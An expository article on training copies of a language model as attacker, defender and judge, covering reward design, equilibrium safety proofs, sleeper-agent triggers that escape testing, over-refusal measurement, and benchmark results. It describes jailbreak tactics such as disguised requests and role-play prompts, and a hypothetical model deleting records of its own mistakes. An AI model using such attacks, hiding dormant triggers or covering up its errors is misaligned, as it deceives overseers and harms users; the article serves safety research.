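# Training competing versions of a model to test one another for unsafe behaviour: methods and limits

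## Copies of a model as attacker, defender and judge

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before a malicious attacker does. People have long done this to large language models. Language models can do it too, on a far larger scale, so developers now have one version of a model attack another and often use a third to judge whether the attack succeeded.

In outline, an exchange begins when the attacker receives a harmful request in plain words. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a program that deletes government files. The attacker rewrites the request so that it looks innocent, perhaps as a question about routine office maintenance. The defender sees only the rewritten text and may refuse, offer something harmless, or write the program. A judge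 then decides whether the answer was unsafe. If it was, the attacker gains a point and the defender loses one; otherwise, the points go the other way. Before the next request, training software adjusts both versions so that whatever earned points becomes a little more likely.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that turn the text so far into a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Copying the weights therefore copies the model. Developers change the weights of a finished model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. Some fine-tuning gives the model worked examples to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a number (the reward), and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.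 This method needs no worked examples, so it suits red teaming, where nobody can write down the best attack in advance.

The judge supplies the reward, which can be as simple as plus one to the defender for a safe answer and minus one for an unsafe one, with the signs reversed for the attacker. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, asked a model a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text explains in detail how to embezzle money, and used the probability of "yes" as the attacker's reward. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, distrust such scores because models give them inconsistently, so their judge compares two answers and picks the better one.

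Many of these systems then grade on a curve. In the method that Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, use, the defender writes several answers to the same attack, and each answer's reward *r* becomes an "advantage":

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If the defender writes four answers, three safe (+1) and one unsafe (−1), the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each safe answer then gets an advantage of about 0.58 and the unsafe one about −1.73, so training pushes harder against the unsafe answer than towards any one safe answer. When all four answers are safe, every advantage is zero and the defender learns nothing from that attack.

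A defender learns nothing from an attacker that always loses. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft describe this problem in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026). When both sides started untrained, the defender dominated because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. They got safer defenders by training the attacker alone first.

### Where the idea came from

Training a model against copies of itself began with games. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM trained a backgammon program on about 1.5 million games against itself, and it came close to the best human players. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), its successor AlphaZero used the same design to learn Go, chess and shogi, though a network trained on one game could not play another well. Self-play works very well in these games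 partly because the rules determine who won, whereas in red teaming a judge decides and can be wrong. Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker may earn its reward by exploiting a weakness in the judge when the defender has done nothing wrong.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) brought language models into the attacker's role on a large scale. The target was a chatbot made from Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, and the attacker was Gopher with a different prompt. The researchers fine-tuned a much smaller Gopher model to recognise offensive text and used it as the judge. They first gave the attacker only the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and let it continue the list. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of the half a million questions this produced, a rate of 3.7%. Only 2.3% of the questions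 were themselves offensive, compared with 36% in a set written by paid human adversaries, so the method found faults that an ordinary user might encounter.

The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, and its questions drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time. But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker had learned to keep asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, because that question drew offensive replies.

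This was the standard trouble with attackers of that period. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes automated attackers as either repeating known strategies or producing novel attacks that fail. Beutel and colleagues tried to get both variety and success. They had one model draw up a long list of different goals, then trained an attacker to make a series of attempts at each goal, with extra reward for attempts that differed in style from the ones before. The target was GPT-4 Turbo:

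| Attacker | Attacks that succeeded | Variety of attacks (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with no training | 1% | 0.24 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 |
| Rewarded for varied style | 79% | 0.14 |

That gain is real, but an attack counted as successful if a moderation filter objected to the answer. Attackers trained over several attempts got an answer that met the specific goal they had been given only 3% of the time, so they had mostly learned to set off the filter.

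Bullwinkel and colleagues reported in 2026 that their attacker still collapsed onto a narrow set of framings. They tried two recent remedies that keep wording varied, but neither restored variety of strategy.

### Who learns, and at what cost

In the 2022 experiment, the attacker learned against a fixed defender. This takes the least compute of any way to train an attacker, because only one set of weights changes, and it is enough for a developer who wants a list of faults. However, the attacker may keep using the same trick, because it continues to work on a fixed defender.

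The obvious remedy is to train the defender too. One way is to have the same model attack under one instruction and defend under another, as in Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam, which leaves only one set of weights to store and update. But the two roles have opposing objectives, and Wen and colleagues expect updates for one to work against updates for the other. Paulus and colleagues go further and argue that a model that will write harmful attacks when suitably prompted is, for that reason, unsafe as a defender. This conclusion seems a little hasty, because writing a trick question about poisons is different from explaining how to make a poison. Still, the worry is reasonable, and a developer who plans to release the defender has to take it seriously.

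Others therefore train two separate versions. Wen and colleagues freeze one while the other learns, then swap; Paulus and colleagues update both at once. Both methods require the resources for a second model, but adapters can reduce this requirement. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) keep one frozen model and train a small adapter for each role, so the roles share most of their weights but what each one learns stays separate.

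Using separate versions also helps because a well-behaved model tends to refuse to write attacks. Wen and colleagues had to fine-tune their attacker on examples before it would take part. For one of their two model families, Paulus and colleagues used an attacker that had already been modified not to refuse.

A single attacker can also be trained against many defenders, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues report in *GPT-Red* (2026) that early runs with one defender often ended in a narrow class of attacks, whereas a varied group of defenders gave the attacker an incentive to look for each one's particular weakness. The training took a lot of computing power, about as much as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model.

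Copies of a model can also evaluate one another without any further training. One copy reads another's answers or records of its work and reports what looks wrong, or, in debate, two copies argue opposite sides before a judge. This takes only the compute needed to run the models. The result is an opinion, however, and a copy may well have the same blind spots as the model it is judging.

### Attack success and over-refusal

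Researchers usually summarise such contests by the attack success rate, the share of attacks that draw an unsafe answer, as decided by a judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that two such rates may not be comparable. They examine a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The older method had one try at each harmful request, while the newer one had 392 tries and counted the best. A request that works only 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

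The judge adds its own distortion. If α is the true rate of unsafe answers, the rate that a researcher should expect to measure is

(share of unsafe answers the judge catches) × α + (share of safe answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail half the time, and a judge that is right on 80% of the answers from each. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, only because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems.

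Even if the attack success rate is measured perfectly, a defender can bring it to zero by refusing everything. As La Malfa and colleagues point out, such a defender is entirely safe but useless. A second measure is therefore needed, over-refusal, which is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports an extreme case in which an existing defence cut attack success against a Llama model to 5.46%, but the defended model refused 75.96% of harmless prompts.

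Safety and usefulness need separate measures, because they do not simply trade off across models. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 openly available models refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones, and found almost no correlation between the two rates (*r* = −0.032). On one benchmark, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B was below 1% on both.

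Even within a single training recipe, a stronger attacker can make the defender safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the same defender against a smaller and a larger attacker. With the larger one, attack success on a set of disguised harmful prompts fell from 31.7% to 21.2%, but the defender's compliance with harmless lookalikes also fell, from 95.6% to 88.8%. Compliance fell even though their training mixes in harmless requests and rewards the defender for answering them helpfully. In Liu and colleagues' version, the attacker also makes harmless requests look suspicious, and wins if the defender refuses them.

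### What testers are looking for

Everything so far concerns unsafe answers that someone draws out of the model, such as a user with a jailbreak or a stranger who plants a prompt injection in a web page the model will read. The attacker's job is to find wording that produces these answers. Some judges score how far an answer goes towards the harmful goal, so an answer that goes partway scores higher than a refusal, and the attacker can improve gradually.

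A model might also act harmfully without anyone urging it to. For example, a model asked to tidy a company's files might delete the records of its own mistakes. In that case, there is no hostile input for an attacker to find. A tester would have to build situations that give the model both the opportunity and some reason to misbehave, which an attacker rewarded for clever phrasing has not learned to do. A judge would have to examine what the model did as well as what it wrote.

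Dormant behaviour is even harder to find. The model behaves well until it encounters a trigger, which could be a phrase, a date or a kind of user, and the tester does not know what the trigger is. Researchers have built such models on purpose and call them sleeper agents. If only the exact trigger works, every attack that lacks it gets the same safe answer and the same reward, so by the arithmetic above the attacker learns nothing about where to look next. It may still find the trigger by luck, or because the trigger resembles something it would have tried anyway.

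Perez and colleagues wrote in 2022 that if no test draws out harm, that is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". A trigger that no attacker produces lies outside that distribution, however many cases are tested.

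## What an equilibrium between attacker and defender would guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that if training brings the attacker and the defender to a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, then the defender answers every prompt safely. That would include prompts with triggers no tester has thought of. The proof is short and, for the game they define, essentially correct. But it depends on several premises, one of which is likely to fail when a model has a dormant behaviour.

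### The game and the proof

The attacker chooses a prompt *x*, perhaps at random from several, and the defender replies with an answer *y*. The judge gives the pair a score *r*(*x*, *y*) between −1 and 1. An unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one scores 0 or more. A refusal scores exactly 0, because it is safe but no help. Let *V* be the average score. The attacker tries to make *V* as low as possible and the defender tries to make it as high as possible:

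min over attackers, max over defenders, of *V* = average of *r*(*x*, *y*)

Whatever one side gains, the other loses, so the game is zero-sum. Prompts and answers have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of each, and the minimax theorem then guarantees that an equilibrium exists if the players may randomise. The safety proof has three steps:

1. The defender could refuse everything, which scores 0 against any attacker. At equilibrium it cannot gain by switching, so its present strategy must already score at least 0. Hence *V* ≥ 0.
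2. Suppose that some prompt draws a negative score from this defender. The attacker could send that prompt every time, and *V* would become negative.
3. The attacker would gain by this, but at equilibrium it has nothing to gain. So no such prompt exists.

The theorem covers bad prompts that nobody has tried, because it requires only that the attacker could send them.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same prompt safely one time and unsafely another. As Wen and colleagues point out, the theorem constrains only the average score over these answers. If the defender gives an unsafe answer, which scores −1, with probability *p*, and otherwise gives the best safe answer, which scores *b*, the average is (1 − *p*)*b* − *p*. This stays at 0 or above as long as *p* ≤ *b*/(1 + *b*). On a harmful request, the best safe answer is a refusal, which scores 0, so *p*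 must also be 0. But on a request whose best safe answer scores 0.5, an equilibrium defender could be unsafe one time in three, provided the attacker does not send that request.

Wen and colleagues close this gap with a stricter notion, subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to each prompt separately, including prompts that the attacker never sends. If the defender sometimes gave an answer that scored below the best available, it could raise its average score by always giving the best one. So every answer it gives is a best answer, and since it could always refuse, every answer scores at least 0.

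This result is stronger, but its proof no longer relies on the attacker. A defender that answers every prompt as well as possible is safe whether or not anyone attacks it. The difficulty is producing such a defender. Wen and colleagues accept that computing the equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for language models, and in the training they use to approximate it, the defender learns only from the prompts it receives.

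### The judge and the end of training

Every score in the proof comes from the judge. If the judge cannot spot subtle security flaws in code and scores flawed code 0.5, a defender that writes such code can be at equilibrium. It even has an incentive to write flawed code rather than refuse.

Training also has to reach the equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues say they do not prove that it will. It can fail to do so even in very simple zero-sum games. Suppose one player chooses a number *u* to minimise the product *uv*, while the other chooses *v* to maximise it. The equilibrium is *u* = *v* = 0. If both players adjust at once in small steps of size η, *u* becomes *u* − η*v* and *v* becomes *v* + η*u*, so the squared distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step and the players spiral outwards. Language models are not this game, and better update rules exist, but convergence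 still has to be shown for any given method. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues still list convergence guarantees for self-play over several turns as future work.

Falling slightly short of equilibrium would weaken the guarantee only slightly. If neither side could gain more than ε by changing strategy, *V* would be at least −ε and no prompt would have an average score below −2ε. The defender would then answer any harmful request unsafely with probability at most 2ε. But nobody can measure ε, because it depends on the best attack in existence. Developers can see only that their own attacker has stopped improving. Liu and colleagues are encouraged that their defender's rate of harmless answers settles near 100% during training, but they measured that rate against the attacker they trained.

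### A trigger the attacker cannot send

Step 2 of the proof assumes that the attacker can switch to any prompt at all. To see how much depends on this, suppose that there are only three prompts. One is benign, and a good answer to it scores 0.5. One is harmful, and the best reply is a refusal, which scores 0. The last contains a trigger, and the best safe reply to it also scores 0. Now compare three defenders:

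| Defender | Benign prompt | Harmful prompt | Trigger prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuser: refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good defender | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sleeper: good except on the trigger | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose the attacker cannot write the trigger and sends the harmful prompt every time. Each defender scores 0, the highest possible score on that prompt. The attacker cannot do better either, because each defender scores 0 or 0.5 on the benign prompt. So all three defenders are in equilibrium with this attacker, and *V* is 0 in each case.

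If the attacker can write the trigger, nothing changes for the refuser or the good defender. But against the sleeper, the attacker switches to the trigger and lowers the score to −1, so the sleeper is no longer in equilibrium.

The theorem therefore holds for an attacker that can send anything, but it does not cover a trigger that the attacker cannot send. More training would not help in that case, because the sleeper and the good defender give the same answers to every prompt the attacker can write and so earn the same rewards.

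The attackers used in training face many such limits. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker must rewrite a given request while keeping its subject and intent, and Liu and colleagues promise safety only against attackers that obey the rules of the game. An attacker that writes only the user's message may also be unable to set a trigger such as a date.

Other limits are a matter of degree. Paulus and colleagues want attacks in natural language, so their method, AdvGame, penalises the attacker for drifting away from the model it started as. At equilibrium, the probability that the attacker writes a given prompt is proportional to

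(probability under the starting model) × exp(attacker's reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and is 0.1 in their experiments. Their rewards have no fixed scale, but suppose for illustration that the trigger earns the attacker 1 and every other prompt earns 0. The attacker then writes the trigger about exp(10), or 22,000, times as often as the starting model would. If the starting model would write it once in a trillion attempts, the attacker at equilibrium writes it about once in 45 million.

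The same kind of penalty applies to the defender. Suppose it initially gives unsafe answers to the trigger 99.9% of the time, and the reward for a safe answer is 1 higher than for an unsafe one. At exact equilibrium, it still answers the trigger unsafely about 4% of the time.

### The defender that refuses everything

A defender that always refuses is safe but useless, yet it is in equilibrium in both versions of the example. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) makes this a central criticism of Self-RedTeam. The paper describes two extreme equilibria, one with a defender that always refuses and one with an "oracle" that gives the best possible answer to every request. In both, the attacker sends only requests for which no answer is better than a refusal. The paper presents these equilibria as giving the defender its lowest and highest possible payoffs, which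 is a little misleading because all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value. The two defenders differ only in how they would treat benign requests, which the attacker never sends.

The refuser's equilibrium breaks down if the attacker sends the benign prompt even 1% of the time, because a defender that answers it then gains 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 over one that refuses. La Malfa and colleagues respond by considering only attackers that stay close to a fully adversarial one. They prove that if two attackers differ by at most δ in the probability they give to any set of prompts, their average scores against the same defender differ by at most 2δ. This keeps the gain from answering small but not zero, so they have to assume separately that it is zero.

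In actual training the attacker does not choose freely between benign and harmful requests. The developer hands out both in equal numbers, and Liu and colleagues reward the attacker for keeping a benign request benign. They also score refusals separately from harm. Wen and colleagues use the same two-part reward, with 1 point at stake for harm and 0.5 for refusal:

| Request | Answer | Harm | Refusal | Defender's total |
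|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmful | Gives unsafe help | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Benign | Gives harmless help | +1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Benign | Refuses | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

A defender that refuses everything averages 1.0 here, while one that treats both kinds of request correctly averages 1.5. So refusing everything is not an equilibrium in this game if the defender can tell even some of the benign requests from the harmful ones. In a footnote, La Malfa and colleagues leave out these starting requests as a simplification without loss of generality, but the omission does lose some generality for this argument, at least.

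The rewards used in training raise a different problem for the theorem, because parts of them are not zero-sum. In Self-RedTeam, both sides earn points for laying out their reasoning in the required format, and the attacker also earns points for a faithful rewrite. The defender loses nothing when the attacker earns these points. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues reinterpret the extra points as penalties for breaking rules. If the penalties were infinite, each side would choose only among strategies that obey the rules, and the game would be zero-sum again. They argue that large finite penalties keep the solution close to the one for infinite penalties, and conclude that the theorem "applies verbatim" to the game with rules.

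The proof does not quite work under these rules, because step 1 relies on a defender that refuses everything and the rules forbid refusing benign requests. One can repair the proof by using a defender that answers benign requests safely and refuses harmful ones, however well the attacker disguises them. If such a defender exists, *V* is at least 0 and the other steps follow. But assuming that such a defender exists is a far larger assumption than that a model can refuse, and it comes close to assuming what the training is meant to produce.

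La Malfa and colleagues take a cleaner approach in *Reflections and Fragments*. They study multi-turn conversations and prove that, if the game scores only malicious ones, no strategy beats refusing everything. (They assume that a conversation consisting only of refusals does no harm.) They then separate the two aims. Among defenders that never fail, they look for the one that is most helpful in its worst benign case. In the three-prompt example, this picks the good defender over the refuser, by 0.5 to 0. But it rules out the sleeper only if "never fail" covers the trigger.

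### Does sharing weights weaken the attacker?

Self-RedTeam uses one set of weights for both attacker and defender. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa and colleagues argue that the two roles then settle into "self-consistency", where attacks no longer put real pressure on the defender. Their argument uses gradients, where the gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that quantity fastest.

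Let π be the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. The defender's objective *J*<sub>D</sub> is the average score, and the attacker's objective *J*<sub>A</sub> is −*J*<sub>D</sub>. The shared weights affect both the prompt and the answer, so the gradient of the defender's objective has two parts:

∇*J*<sub>D</sub> = *a* + *d*

*a* = average of *r*(*x*, *y*) ∇log π(*x*)

*d* = average of *r*(*x*, *y*) ∇log π(*y* | *x*)

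Moving the weights along *a* makes the model write prompts on which the defender does well, and moving them along *d* makes it give better answers. The defender's gradient is *a* + *d*, and the attacker's is −(*a* + *d*). These sum to zero, so a model that followed both in full would learn nothing.

La Malfa and colleagues write the sum as *d* − *a* instead. The sum takes this form when each role learns only from its own text, so that the defender's reward changes the probability of the answer and the attacker's reward changes the probability of the prompt. Liu and colleagues train their model this way, so the formula fairly describes the practice, although it does not follow from the objectives that La Malfa and colleagues define.

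La Malfa and colleagues define the attacker's and defender's objectives as exact opposites, so the full gradients can never point the same way. Any gain for the defender is an equal loss for the attacker, whether or not the two share weights. This makes their next step less sound. They consider an update for the defender alone, and warn that if the two gradients point the same way, improving the defender also raises the attacker's objective.

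One can make a better argument from *d* − *a*. Take a small step of size η in that direction, and measure how far each role moves in the direction its own reward favours:

defender's progress = η(|*d*|² − *a*·*d*)

attacker's progress = η(|*a*|² − *a*·*d*)

With separate weights, the term *a*·*d* disappears. With shared weights, it is positive if *a* and *d* partly agree, and it then slows both roles by the same amount. If it is negative, it speeds both up by the same amount. The term cancels out of the change in the average score, which is η(|*d*|² − |*a*|²) whether the weights are shared or separate. The roles may well interfere with each other, but the algebra does not show that the attacker suffers more than the defender, and only measurement could show how large the interference is.

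The two roles' different instructions also matter, because they allow one set of weights to behave in two ways. La Malfa and colleagues drop these instructions in the same footnote as the starting requests. If the model worked like a lookup table, with separate entries for each situation, *a*·*d* would be zero and sharing weights would have no drawback. Real networks reuse a lot between tasks, so some overlap is likely, though how much is unclear.

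La Malfa and colleagues also object that whenever the defender withstands an attack, training makes the model less likely to write that attack again. But any attacker should drop attacks that fail, even one whose weights are separate from the defender's. How heavily failures count matters more. Liu and colleagues compare each reward with the average for the same role, and found this critical for one model to learn both roles. Suppose that rewards are ±1 and the defender wins 90% of the time. Subtracting the attacker's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives −0.33 for a failed attack and +3 for a successful one. If the two roles were pooled, the figures would be −1 and +1, and most of the attacker's training signal would come from discouraging failed attacks.

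One version of the objection does hold. In steps 2 and 3 of the safety proof, the attacker switches to a new prompt while the defender stays the same. With shared weights, this requires the model to learn a new attack without changing how it defends. La Malfa and colleagues are therefore right that the theory calls for distinct policies. Their method, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, gives each role its own adapter, so the attacker can affect the defender only through the prompts it writes. Their attackers succeeded more often than Self-RedTeam's, but their method also replaced full fine-tuning with small adapters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing weights.

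### Objectives that are not exact opposites

Paulus and colleagues reject the zero-sum game itself. Their defender should answer benign requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. If the attacker's reward is the defender's reward with the sign reversed, the attacker wins whenever the defender does either job badly, so it could win by making the defender produce gibberish. Paulus and colleagues think this makes the attacker's task too easy, and that a defender trained against such attacks will not be robust.

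An alternative is to reward the attacker and defender for opposite outcomes. On a harmful request, the defender earns its reward for deflecting and the attacker earns its reward if the defender complies. On a benign request, the defender earns its reward for complying and the attacker for making it deflect. Gibberish then helps neither side. To win, the attacker has to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a benign one, or the reverse, and it loses automatically if its rewrite changes the meaning of the original request.

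The choice of judge determines how far the gibberish objection applies to Self-RedTeam. In the theorem's game, the judge grades quality, so the attacker gains if a benign request draws gibberish where a good answer would have scored 0.5. In the training that Liu and colleagues describe, the judge can be a classifier that only labels whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. Gibberish would presumably count as harmless and not a refusal, so it would earn the defender full marks on a benign request. The defender then has little reason to make sense, which is almost the reverse of the risk that worries Paulus and colleagues. Liu and colleagues found that training on the game's rewards alone can lower the quality of conversation, and they mix in ordinary fine-tuning to restore it.

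The safety argument still holds when the attacker's and defender's rewards are not exactly opposed. For a harmful request, ignoring the penalties for drifting, the defender at equilibrium deflects every rewrite the attacker actually sends, because deflecting is its best reply. If some other rewrite drew unsafe help, the attacker would switch to it. So no rewrite within the attacker's reach draws unsafe help. This requires only that the attacker's reward is highest for unsafe help and the defender's is highest for deflecting, so the two rewards need not be opposed on gibberish.

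Paulus and colleagues also show that, with the penalties included, their game has exactly one equilibrium, so there is no other equilibrium in which the defender refuses everything. In that equilibrium the defender knows the original request and whether it was harmful, but the defender they train sees only the rewritten prompt. If the attacker can turn a harmful request and a benign one into the same words, a defender that sees only those words can't respond correctly to both.

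## Experiments in which attacker and defender learn together

None of the teams that train attacker and defender together shows that its training reaches an equilibrium, so the case for the method depends on how the trained defenders behave under attack. Self-RedTeam, which uses one set of weights for both roles, reports the most complete measurements. Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play and AdvGame came later and separate the roles in different ways. Both also ran their own tests on Self-RedTeam's models, which is a useful check on the original results.

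### A round of Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues begin with 26,000 plain requests, or seeds, from WildJailbreak, a large synthetic collection of prompts. Half are harmful. The rest are benign but resemble harmful requests in form, such as a request for a program that reads public government files. Half the seeds of each kind go straight to the defender. The others go to the attacker, and each of these starts a round of the game:

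1. The attacker reads the seed and some instructions on how to win. It writes out its reasoning and then a new version of the request.
2. The defender sees the new request but not the attacker's reasoning. It also reasons in private before it answers.
3. The judge, a classifier named WildGuard with 7 billion weights, reads the request and the answer but neither side's reasoning. It gives three yes-or-no labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
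4. The training software turns the labels into rewards and adjusts the shared weights.

The rewards add up as follows:

defender's reward = harm + refusal + format

attacker's reward = −harm − refusal + format + faithfulness

The harm and refusal terms form the same two-part reward that MAGIC uses. The judge labels each request harmful or benign, and this label determines whether a refusal was right. The attacker earns the faithfulness term if its new request gets the same label as the seed.

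A defender that refuses everything does badly on benign seeds. Rewriting these seeds also makes them useful training, because the defender has to learn to distinguish requests that only look suspicious from harmful ones. Without the faithfulness term, the attacker could turn benign seeds into harmful requests, and the defender would soon gain little from answering anything.

However, the faithfulness term depends only on the label, not on whether the attacker stays on the seed's subject as instructed. The attacker can therefore change the subject without losing reward.

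Self-RedTeam generates only one answer per request, so the software compares each reward with the rest of the batch, separately for each role.

Alongside the game, the model trains on 30,000 ordinary examples to preserve its conversational ability. Half the prompts are benign requests from WildJailbreak and half come from a general collection. The starting model wrote an answer to each prompt, then used the prompt and answer to write reasoning that might have led to that answer. A full training run takes two to four hours on four high-end GPUs.

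### How much safer the defender became

For Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, Liu and colleagues compare self-play with the more usual method of training a defender on a fixed set of requests. The conversation score is the percentage of answers that a judge model prefers to GPT-4o's, adjusted for length:

| Version of Qwen2.5-14B | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, HarmBench | Disguised benign requests answered | Conversation score |
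|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9 |
| Fixed requests | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0 |
| Fixed requests, with added fine-tuning | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5 |
| Self-play, with added fine-tuning | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1 |

The WildJailbreak prompts here are disguised harmful requests, and HarmBench is a standard test set with ready-made jailbreaks. The version that Liu and colleagues propose, self-play with the added fine-tuning, cuts the success rate of the WildJailbreak attacks from 74.2% to 37.2%. The comparable defender trained on fixed requests cuts it to 50.5%.

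The comparison with the defender trained on fixed requests matters more than the one with the original model, because almost any safety training would improve on the original. But it may overstate the benefit of self-play. Liu and colleagues describe rewriting requests only for the versions that have an attacker, so the defender trained on fixed requests seems to have practised on plain requests and then been tested on disguised ones. Training it on a fixed set of disguised requests might have closed some of the gap.

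The advantage is also uneven across tests. On WildJailbreak, which supplied the seeds, self-play beats fixed requests for every model in the study. It has no such advantage on DAN, a set of jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. With the added fine-tuning, DAN attacks succeed at almost the same rate against both kinds of defender:

| Model | Self-play | Fixed requests |
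|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.6% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.9% | 23.0% |

HarmBench is mixed, with a gain at 14B and none at 7B.

Without the added fine-tuning, self-play does much better on DAN. It cuts attack success on the 14B model to 4.0%, compared with 12.2% for training on fixed requests, and the smaller Qwen models also do better with self-play than with fixed requests. So what the Qwen defenders learn in the game probably extends beyond WildJailbreak, and the added fine-tuning then undoes much of it.

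Liu and colleagues add this fine-tuning because they think training only on the game's rewards harms conversation. Their results suggest that the private reasoning does more harm. When they trained the 14B model by self-play without reasoning or the added fine-tuning, its conversation score was 37.7 and WildJailbreak attack success was 30.8%. This model was about as good at conversation as the version they propose, and safer on this test. Scores on a test of following precise instructions also suggest that reasoning does more harm. The original model scored 80.4%, the model trained by self-play without reasoning scored 79.9%, and the one trained with reasoning scored 69.1%.

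The reasoning did help Llama, though. The trained Llama model answered 52.8% of the disguised benign requests without it, 85.2% with it, and 93.6% with both reasoning and the added fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama model that had already been modified to stop it refusing requests. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 99.1% to 24.0%, but the share of disguised benign requests that the model answered also fell, from 99.2% to 80.6%.

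An attacker that adapts to its target is a harder test than a fixed list of prompts. X-Teaming spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, with GPT-4o planning the attack and a Qwen model carrying it out. Liu and colleagues ran it on 50 harmful requests, with ten plans for each. After training, the attack's success rate fell from 88% to 62% for the 3B Qwen model, from 88% to 80% for the 7B and from 76% to 66% for the 14B. The 7B model's improvement amounts to only four of the 50 requests. These results are poor for a defence but not very surprising, since the attacker used in training sends only one message.

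PAIR, which refines a single message over repeated attempts, is closer to the attacks the defender trained against. Its success rate against the 14B model fell from 21.8% to 10.8%.

### Keeping the attacks varied

A defender learns only from the attacks it receives, so a varied attacker should be a better teacher. Liu and colleagues measured variety by overlap in wording, by similarity in meaning, and by tactic. For tactics, they took about 250 late attacks from a self-play attacker and as many from an attacker trained against a fixed defender. GPT-4o then assigned each attack its main tactic from a published list of 35. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of attacks that use tactic *i*, the entropy is

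*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log₂ *p*<sub>i</sub>

and 2<sup>*H*</sup> is the effective number of tactics. This is 1 if every attack uses the same tactic and 5 if five tactics are equally common.

The attacker with a fixed defender used one tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed scenario, in 86.3% of its attacks, and its effective number of tactics was 1.9. It also repeatedly wrote attacks about disinformation campaigns, whatever the seed's topic, and the faithfulness reward does not prevent this. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, and the effective number was 4.6.

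This clear difference makes sense, because once the defender learns to resist a trick, the attacker has to find another. Yet five tactics account for 99% of the self-play attacks, so most of the tactics on the list are rarely used. On the meaning-based measure, where a higher score indicates more variety, an untrained Llama attacker scored 0.832 and the self-play attacker 0.866. Self-play seems mostly to preserve the model's original variety, while training against a fixed defender destroys it.

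Liu and colleagues also argue that the attacks are new because the untrained model predicts them poorly. They measure this by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step. The untrained attacker's prompts had a perplexity of 8.6 and the trained attacker's 24.7. But garbled text also has high perplexity, so these figures would be weak evidence of new attacks without the count of tactics.

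### An adapter for each role

Sharing weights caused at least one visible problem. The Llama attacker refused to write an attack in 25.3% of samples, while the Qwen attackers refused in at most 0.11%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Llama's strong tendency to refuse, which carries over into the attacker's role when both roles use the same weights.

Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, from La Malfa and colleagues, keeps the game and the judge but freezes the model and trains one adapter for each role. Suppose that a frozen table of weights *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, or 16 million numbers. The adapter replaces *W* with

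*W* + *BA*

where *B* has 4,000 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,000 columns. Only *A* and *B* change in training, and together they hold 128,000 numbers. The 16 is the adapter's rank, and a higher rank lets it learn more complicated changes. The largest adapters that La Malfa and colleagues trained, at rank 32 on the 14B model, add about 2% to its size.

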